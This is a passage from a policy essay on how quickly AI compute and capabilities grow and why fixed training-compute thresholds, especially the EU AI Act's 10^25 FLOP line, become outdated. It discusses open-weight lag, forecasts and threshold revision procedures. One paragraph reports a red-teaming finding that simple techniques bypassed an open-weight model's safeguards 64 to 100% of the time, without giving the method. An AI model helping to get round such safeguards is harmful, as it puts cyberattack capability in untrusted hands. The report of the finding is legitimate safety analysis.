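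Some of the disagreement may reflect a real difference between small and large models. A 2024 study estimated a 22,000-fold saving over ten years, or 2.7 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that for small training runs, around 10^16 FLOP, the saving over the decade could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year. Computer chips improving at the pace of Moore's law would have brought a 32-fold improvement over the same period.

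A few inventions account for most of the progress, and they help large models most. At 2023 compute levels, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which today's language models use. Most of the rest came from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. A yearly rate averages out these jumps, and a rate for the largest models may be quite wrong for small ones.

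For large models, three to six times a year looks like a sensible working range. The higher figures are possible but depend heavily on their assumptions.

The rate may also be rising. In 2026, METR assessed how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration. That would be the best evidence yet for Raskin and Harris's claim that "AI makes stronger AI", but outsiders cannot check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

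### Bigger training runs and falling costs

As methods improve, developers also use more compute each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the growth at 4.6-fold in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The main cause is rising investment in the largest run, which has grown about threefold a year. A dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Together, these two factors would increase compute 3.9-fold a year, and longer training runs presumably account for most of the remaining growth.

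Spending can't keep growing this fast indefinitely. In Epoch AI's median projection, the hardware for the largest training run costs $200 billion by 2030, and investment then grows by only 20% a year because electricity and chips are limited.

Gains in compute and in the efficiency of training methods multiply. If a developer has five times as much compute as a year earlier and its methods are three times as efficient, it can train a model that would have needed fifteen times its earlier compute with the old methods.

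Training a model to match last year's standard, by contrast, gets cheaper. If the compute required falls threefold a year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute as the year before, the cost falls nearly fourfold a year. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, a model needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022, and better methods alone would have cut that to about 1,000 by 2024. More efficient methods for running models can also immediately lower the price of using them, without a new training run.

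The prices that users pay are harder to turn into a yearly rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models at the start of September 2026. The best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on an index of general ability, at 60% of the price. Mozilla also found an open-weight model that was two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. These comparisons cover a single moment, so they don't show how fast prices fall. They also use prices per token (a word or part of a word), and a cheaper model may use more tokens to finish the same job.

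### How long does a lead last?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lead of closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

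Several other leading open-weight models were about two to six months behind when their weights came out. Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, by 175.

Other measures mostly give longer gaps. On Epoch AI's own index, the gap has averaged four months since January 2026, and Mozilla gets 4.4 months from METR's time horizons. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found that the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached in cybersecurity six to seven months earlier.

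Part of the variation comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Raschka adds that companies may have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models, in which case the true lead is even longer.

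Anthropic tried to use such a lead in spring 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to trusted defenders. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

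Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training, as Barnett notes, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single hard drive.

### The change over the life of a rule

A quantity that grows by a factor of *g* each year grows by *g*^*n* in *n* years. The table shows this growth over six months, two years and five years, used as rough lifetimes for official guidance, a regulation and a statute respectively.

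| What changes | Factor a year (*g*) | Six months (*g*^0.5) | Two years (*g*^2) | Five years (*g*^5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length, doubling every seven months | 3.3 | 1.8 | 11 | 380 |
| Task length, doubling every four months | 8 | 2.8 | 64 | 33,000 |
| Compute saved by better methods, low estimate | 3 | 1.7 | 9 | 243 |
| Compute saved by better methods, middle estimate | 6 | 2.4 | 36 | 7,800 |
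| Compute saved by better methods, high estimate | 60 | 7.7 | 3,600 | 780 million |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Fall in the cost of training to a fixed standard (3 × 1.3) | 3.9 | 2.0 | 15 | 900 |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5 | 2.2 | 25 | 3,100 |

The last column is arithmetic, not a forecast. Starting from 12 hours, five years of four-month doublings would give a time horizon of about 390,000 hours, or about 200 years of one person's work. After five years at the high estimate for better methods, a machine that now needs 317 years for a training run of 10^25 FLOP would get the same result in 13 seconds, though both rates would surely break down before then.

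The two-year column is easier to believe, and even there the slowest rate for better methods gives a ninefold change. Over four years, that rate gives an 81-fold change, and the FAA took more than four years to draft and adopt its drone identification rule.

### Benchmarks, real work and adoption

Benchmarks could exaggerate how fast AI is improving at practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of the six lead Epoch's index of capabilities. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgment, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and those are also the easiest subjects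 to build benchmarks from.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the gap between METR-style estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete and the tasks it completes inside OpenAI and Google, using data both companies have published. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam obtained the estimates by converting scores on Epoch's general index, so they are not METR's own measurements, but the difference is too large for the conversion alone to explain.

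The gap between benchmark results and practical ability affects the rate of progress only if the gap changes over time. If benchmarks always overstate practical ability 33-fold, or about five doublings, then at four months per doubling practical ability would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months but improve just as fast. This would give regulators some extra time, but only once. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, practical ability is improving more slowly than the table shows, but four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish whether the gap is widening.

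A separate objection is that people take up inventions slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes this argument. It distinguishes advances in AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from adoption, which moves only as fast as organisations change. Its main precedent is electricity, from which factories gained little for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. Hospitals and courts would have further reasons for caution, since existing law already restricts them and their mistakes can do serious harm. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the weak results on METR's open-ended tasks were no surprise.

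The argument is convincing for most of the economy but weaker for two groups that do not have to wait for institutions to change. A criminal who downloads GLM-5.3 can use it without retraining a workforce or constructing a building. AI companies adopt their own products quickly, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, so slow adoption elsewhere does not necessarily slow AI research.

### Which speed matters for which rule?

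How quickly rules about the use of AI in hiring, lending or medicine become outdated depends mostly on how quickly those fields adopt it. Revising the rules every five years may be enough, particularly because general law already covers much of the harm.

Rules that keep a dangerous capability in trusted hands depend on the open-weight gap, the time it takes open-weight models to match the best closed ones. On current figures, these rules give defenders about three to seven months, so work on any protective measure that takes longer to set up has to begin before the capability appears. Rules that rely on high cost to keep people out also give only temporary protection, because the cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls by half in about six months.

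For rules that require developers to test their models, the important speed is how fast models outgrow the tests. METR's first task suite, from March 2025, needed a larger replacement within a year, and the replacement was nearing its limit by May 2026. A statute that specified either suite would have gone out of date before most legislatures could amend it.

Two of these rates affect a rule that sets a training compute threshold. As training runs get bigger, more models exceed the threshold, and as methods improve, models below it become more capable.

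## Why does a compute threshold go out of date?

As training runs get bigger, a regulator would have to raise a compute threshold to avoid covering ordinary models. But better methods let developers train capable models with less compute, so the regulator would also have to lower the threshold to keep covering those models.

### What made training compute attractive

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained the first compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act followed in 2024 with 10^25 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU's threshold remains in force.

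Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, explain why compute thresholds are appealing. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips and secure the funding. Compute is counted in operations, so the figure is comparable across hardware, and a cloud company's billing records could confirm it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, because training runs that large are expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop.

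Above all, models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. When developers increase compute together with data and parameters, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve, a pattern called a scaling law. Practical skills improve less smoothly. Early models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator could therefore expect a much larger training run to produce a more capable model, but could not know which new skills it would have.

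Testing a model's abilities would be more direct than measuring its training compute, but it can't be done before the model exists. By contrast, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that a developer knows whether a model will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before its final pretraining run begins. The SALT I negotiators similarly counted what they could observe.

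### Estimating the compute of a training run

For a standard large language model, in which every parameter helps to process every token, a simple formula gives the training compute:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token: two to run the token through the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

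6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a real model of about this size, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued for the AI Act, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would need about 84 days for the run above. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, since a large gap would suggest that one is wrong.

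Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. One of the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has more than six times as many parameters but was trained on far less text, and took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The company that owns the chips can easily measure the compute it uses, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores. On models whose compute it knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the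 EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has set up an independent technical check.

The rules for what counts toward the threshold also need revising. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, but the EU counts cumulative compute, including later training and the generation of artificial training data. If a developer privately generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. It leaves out safety tests and failed experiments, and warns that its list of exclusions "may change as technology evolves".

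### More models cross a fixed line every year

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They worked in April 2025 from Epoch AI's database of notable models, using 296 entries from 2017 to 2023. Their method has four steps:

1. Project the total computation that AI will use. In the median case it grows 4.1-fold a year, a compromise between the 6.3-fold growth in past training compute and a published forecast of 3.4-fold.
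2. Assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
3. Let the largest run of each year use between 5% and 50% of the training compute, and divide the whole among size classes as developers have done in the past. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took 90%.
4. Draw models at random in each size class until its compute runs out, and count those above the threshold.

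They ran this 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Threshold (FLOP) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

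The median number of new models above 10^25 also rises each year, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold would delay the growth in the number of models above it by about two years, since the median count above 10^26 at the end of 2027 is 47, close to the 45 above 10^25 at the end of 2025.

Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the predicted range. They treat this as considerable evidence for the forecast. That seems too generous, because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. The 2024 result is a slightly better test. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch AI had found 24, but Kumar and Manning had already set the size of that year's largest run to match the database.

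Later counts fit the forecast so far. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that were probably below the line but that it could not rule out. The 33 confirmed models had already reached the bottom of the forecast range for the end of that year, and all 55 would have exceeded the median. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* in April 2026 that tens more were likely to pass the EU line in the coming months. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the whole of 2026 is 32 more.

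Outsiders can no longer count exactly how many models exceed the threshold. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it gave no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch included those eight because they performed well and their makers had enough chips.

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that about 30 notable models would exceed the 10^26 threshold by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. Kumar and Manning forecast 24 for the same date. By 2030, Epoch AI's median is 235 and its scenarios range from 61 to 528. The two forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. But even in Epoch AI's low scenario, a regulator would have dozens of models to oversee by 2030.

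The number of models the law will cover could be lower than these figures, because some large models are available only in China and it is unclear whether the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to video generators. It could also be higher, because companies that substantially modify someone else's model may take on duties of their own, and the database omits models that nobody considered notable.

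Erben and colleagues think that a threshold of 10^25 already covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommend raising it to 10^26 and suggest concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, more than 20 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2026, so the higher threshold would also cover too many models little more than a year after the study came out in October 2025.

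The threshold is also becoming a poorer guide to which companies can afford regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch AI estimates that it used more compute than GPT-4, which Sam Altman said cost over $100 million. Altman's figure may include more than the training run, so the two costs are not strictly comparable. Still, as a run of 10^25 FLOP gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to pay for one, and the resulting duties will be a heavier burden for them.

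### Capable models fall below the line

Better methods cause the opposite error. Suppose that 10^25 FLOP is enough for some dangerous ability today, and that the compute needed for it falls threefold a year, the low end of the working range for large models. A developer then needs 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three:

10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

Developers already use that much compute on very small models. One of the European Commission's examples, with just 1.7 billion parameters, took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Such a model won't necessarily match today's leading models in three years, because measured efficiency gains have been smaller for small training runs. But even if the real saving is several times less than the formula implies, a model that did match them would still be far below the EU threshold.

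A regulator would have to cut the threshold to a third each year to keep covering the same ability, but raise it about fivefold each year, in step with the largest runs, to keep covering only the leading models. Starting from 10^25, the first policy would bring the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 after three years, and the second would bring it to 1.25 × 10^27, about 3,400 times higher.

Whether a compute threshold needs to change depends on the purpose of the rule, which Erben and colleagues say lawmakers have left open. If officials mainly want early notice of new abilities, it does little harm to miss later models that reach the same abilities with less compute. Leading developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models, so the first model with a new ability will probably be well above the threshold. If the aim is to control a dangerous ability wherever it appears, the threshold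 will miss more and more of the models that have it. Efficiency gains are therefore a reason to lower the threshold, but Erben and colleagues also give two reasons to raise it: society may learn to cope with an ability that once seemed dangerous, and regulators have limited staff.

Some models fell below the general threshold from the beginning. Pistillo and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took very little compute by the standards of large language models. Specialised biological models could be dangerous at that scale, so the Biden order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A single general threshold low enough to cover them would also have covered hundreds of harmless models.

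### Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

When lawmakers set their thresholds, most of a model's ability came from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text. Other sources of ability now matter more, and they do not fit the old relationship between compute and performance.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 20% of the training compute for its R1 model on the stages after pretraining, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. They say they would probably not have expected such a shift a year earlier. The gain can be large relative to the compute used. Pistillo and colleagues report that improvements made after pretraining can raise a model's ability as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Two models trained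 with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly in ability, depending on how their developers divided it between pretraining and later stages.

Inference compute further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a developer or user can choose how much compute to use for each answer. With the same training compute, a model can solve problems by working through a long chain of reasoning, or by trying several times and keeping the best result, that it fails to solve when it answers at once. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 study of how outside auditors could check AI companies, makes the same point about thresholds, finding that reinforcement learning and inference compute have both grown in importance relative to pretraining.

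Epoch AI would not estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as o1 from their test scores, because extra computation at the time of answering had raised the scores. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Training compute grew at roughly the same fivefold rate before and after that date, so something other than total training compute must explain much of the difference.

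In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student can learn much of what the teacher does using far less compute. The Commission's guidelines do not add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, so that total leaves out most of the computation that produced the student's abilities. This choice is defensible, since one teacher may have many students, but it makes the total a weaker measure of what the student can do.

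*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none attaches any obligation to inference compute. Adding one would be awkward because developers rarely publish how much inference compute their models use, and the amount depends on decisions customers make long after release. Over a popular model's lifetime, inference may use far more compute than training did, but that total mostly reflects how many people use the model rather than what it can do for any one of them.

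*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) warned that almost every major AI rule relied on pretraining scale being the main source of progress, just as that source might be "hitting a wall". The overall figures show no slowdown. Frontier training compute was still growing fivefold a year in late 2026, although some of that growth may have gone to reinforcement learning. Caputo's concern about regulation holds up better than the prediction about pretraining, because abilities from other sources make total training compute less informative about what a model can do, even if pretraining never slows.

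### Is a crude first filter good enough?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are a poor proxy for risk. In Ansari's summary, Hooker considers them shortsighted because they leave out capability gains made at inference and rely on a stable relationship between compute and capability that the evidence does not support. On this view, more compute does not always mean more risk, and much of the danger depends on how people use a model after its release.

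Heim and Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*, which has the same main title as the Commission study that Heim also co-wrote. They concede that compute is an imperfect proxy but argue that it is still the most suitable measure for an initial filter to pick out models for officials to examine more closely. They say the threshold should trigger duties such as notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards a model needs. Pistillo and colleagues similarly call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and want regulators to have the power to update it.

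The two sides disagree more about what a threshold has to do than about the facts. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds researchers divided between those who support well-designed compute thresholds, those who would avoid them and those who would use them only alongside other measures of risk. Nearly all of them accept that compute predicts risk imperfectly. Heim and Koessler in effect propose using a compute threshold the way a doctor uses an imprecise screening test, which is useful if a better test follows.

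The defence that a compute threshold is only a first filter works well against the complaint that thresholds cover too much. If crossing the threshold means sending a notice and running some tests, the developer of a harmless model has a modest amount of extra work, and officials can move on once the tests clear the model. The defence is much weaker against the complaint that thresholds cover too little, because nobody runs those tests on the models that the filter misses. Efficiency gains, distillation and inference compute all increase the number of such models.

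A compute threshold meant as a filter also has to be used only as a filter. Under the EU's Act, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. But Caputo expects regulators to rely on the number more than the word "presumption" suggests, since a regulator with few staff needs a clear cutoff for deciding where to look. If that happens, the number's accuracy matters a great deal, and Hooker's objections keep much of their force.

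On balance, the filter argument justifies having a compute threshold but not leaving it unchanged for years. Heim and Koessler themselves call for updates and additional measures. Compute's main advantage over rival metrics is that it is available before a model exists, so once training is finished, evidence about what the model can do should count for more than the number of operations used to train it.

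### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A law could avoid constant amendments by defining its threshold relative to other models. For example, it could cover every model whose training compute is at least a tenth of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning call this a "frontier-connected" threshold, and suggest that a regulator could fix it for three months at a time, based on the largest model existing at the start of each period.

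If the largest run is the one for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the line would be a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. Of the 25 models with a compute estimate on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only four exceed the line and two are exactly on it. The 400-billion-parameter model in the worked example, at 3.6 × 10^25, would be exempt. In 2024 it would have been far above the line, which would have been 3.8 × 10^24 because Kumar and Manning took GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 as the largest run.

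In one forecast, a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest run lowers the median to 6 to 8, and dropping it to about a thirtieth raises the median to 20 to 24. A regulator could plan its staffing around these numbers, although the 90% interval for the one-tenth cutoff in 2028 is wide, from 7 to 35 models.

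Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing compute among models in the same proportions relative to the largest run, and their forecast of a constant number of models near the top largely follows from that assumption. Past counts give some support to a constant number but vary more, with 7 models within a factor of ten of the year's largest run in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI projects slow growth to 11 models a year by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 3 to 56.

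The main drawback of a relative threshold is that a developer cannot know in advance whether its model will cross it. A company can check a fixed threshold before training by multiplying parameters by tokens, but a relative threshold also depends on how much compute its rivals have used, which they usually keep secret. A training run of 84 days takes up most of a three-month period, so the regulator may well have moved the threshold by the time the model is ready.

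This uncertainty runs mostly in one direction, because the largest run so far can only get larger. A company that plans to stay below today's line can therefore be confident of staying exempt, unless the regulator discovers that it overestimated the record, which could happen if it relied on outside estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Models* database treats even its "confident" figures as accurate only to within a factor of three, and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of thirty. A company above today's line may have to prepare for duties that no longer apply when it releases the model.

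Erben and colleagues mention a variant that ties the threshold to the overall trend in frontier compute rather than to a single record-setting run. If officials published the expected increase beforehand, developers could plan around it. One exceptionally large run would also no longer exempt everyone else's models. However, the schedule could become inaccurate if the trend changed, and someone would have to correct it.

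Any threshold that rises with the frontier makes the problem of efficient models worse, since an exempt model becomes no safer when a competitor trains a bigger one. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between a fixed and a rising threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the leaders. Other researchers have proposed accounting for efficiency by counting "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP as of 2023, and each year officials would calculate how much compute achieves the same result with current methods.

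Pistillo and colleagues object that there is no agreed way to make that calculation. Current estimates of how fast methods improve would lead to very different thresholds. If methods improve twofold a year, the adjusted threshold after three years is 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. If they improve sixfold a year, it is 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 27 times lower.

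## How well has the EU AI Act kept up with new models?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new law. France, Germany and some experts had asked for a revision by July 2025, but the threshold appears unchanged as of December 2026. Over the same period, the EU amended other parts of the Act through its full legislative procedure, so slow lawmaking explains less of the delay than one might expect.

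### From the 2021 proposal to enforcement

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It would have banned a few uses, set detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and required only transparency for others such as chatbots. It had no chapter on general-purpose models. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, describes the original design as neutral between technologies, with the provider of each AI system mainly accountable for it. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, lawmakers, who were still negotiating the Act, added separate rules for the models underlying such products.

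Those models already existed when the drafters finished the text they upset, as with SALT I and the multiple-warhead missiles. OpenAI had published its work on GPT-3 almost a year before the Commission's proposal. The drafters had much less evidence of how people would use such models until ChatGPT came out in 2022.

The table sets the main legal steps beside models of the same date. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

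| Date | Legal step | Models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| December 2023 | The Parliament and the Council agree on a text that includes the 10^25 threshold | GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26; at least 33 models above the threshold |
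| August 2026 | The Commission gains enforcement powers | Claude Mythos Preview, which can build cyberattacks by itself |
| December 2026 | The threshold still appears to be 10^25 | Claude Fable 5.2; a median forecast of 77 models above the threshold by the end of the year |

When negotiators agreed on the threshold, GPT-4 was at about twice that level. Twenty months later, when the duties began, Grok 4 was at about fifty times the threshold. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) could still describe models with systemic risk as the work of "a handful of companies".

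Lawmakers agreed on the new chapter about a year after ChatGPT's release, which is quick for the EU. Developers' duties under it began twenty months later, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short.

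### How Article 51 classifies a model

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it can consider factors such as test results and the number of users.

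The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities shifts as the most advanced models improve, but this threshold stays the same. In December 2023, the definition and the threshold covered much the same models, but they no longer do. Llama 3.1 405B is still well above the threshold, though it is far less capable than Claude Fable 5.2.

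A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider, and that if it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Arguments based on safeguards generally fail, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. The provider can send further evidence later, which matters because the first notification may be due before the model has been trained.

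This right to contest could in principle correct an outdated threshold one model at a time, with no change to the law, but it requires dozens of decisions instead of one. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, that is about one person for every two models above the threshold.

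Designation has the opposite weakness. Officials can act on an efficient small model that has become dangerous, but the European Commission does not expect providers to notify it of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOPs. Officials therefore have to notice the danger themselves, which is the first stage of revision lag.

The Act also has a less obvious gap for new versions of old models. The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pretraining run as one model, whatever name the company sells it under. It says that nobody can yet draw a good line between important and unimportant changes, and that its approach gives companies legal certainty. But models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that this grace period may cover "a 'release' happening now". Later training can add so much ability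 that a company could release a far more capable model in 2026 that EU law treats as already on the market before August 2025. Outsiders might be unable to tell whether the grace period applies, because that can depend on unpublished details of training.

### Changing the threshold by delegated act

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. In a document from early 2025, the Commission wrote that it "may" update the threshold, either by changing the number or by adding further thresholds. A year later, it wrote that it "shall adjust this threshold when necessary". The second wording is closer to the law, but the Commission still judges when a change is necessary.

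Article 97 of the Act and the EU's general rules on delegated acts set out the procedure:

1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts from the member states.
2. It normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
3. It adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council.
4. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They can block the act but cannot rewrite it.
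5. If neither objects, the act takes effect. They can also end the wait early by both telling the Commission that they will not object.

The objection period therefore lasts three to six months. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by about half in three months and slightly more than double in six. This growth is a real drawback of the delay, but it is small compared with the tenfold increase that some experts want.

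### Guidelines and the Code of Practice

The Commission also has two faster instruments, though neither can change the 10^25 figure. The first is guidance on how it interprets the law. The Act defines a general-purpose model only in words, as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A small company could hardly tell from this whether its model qualified. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, under which a model qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

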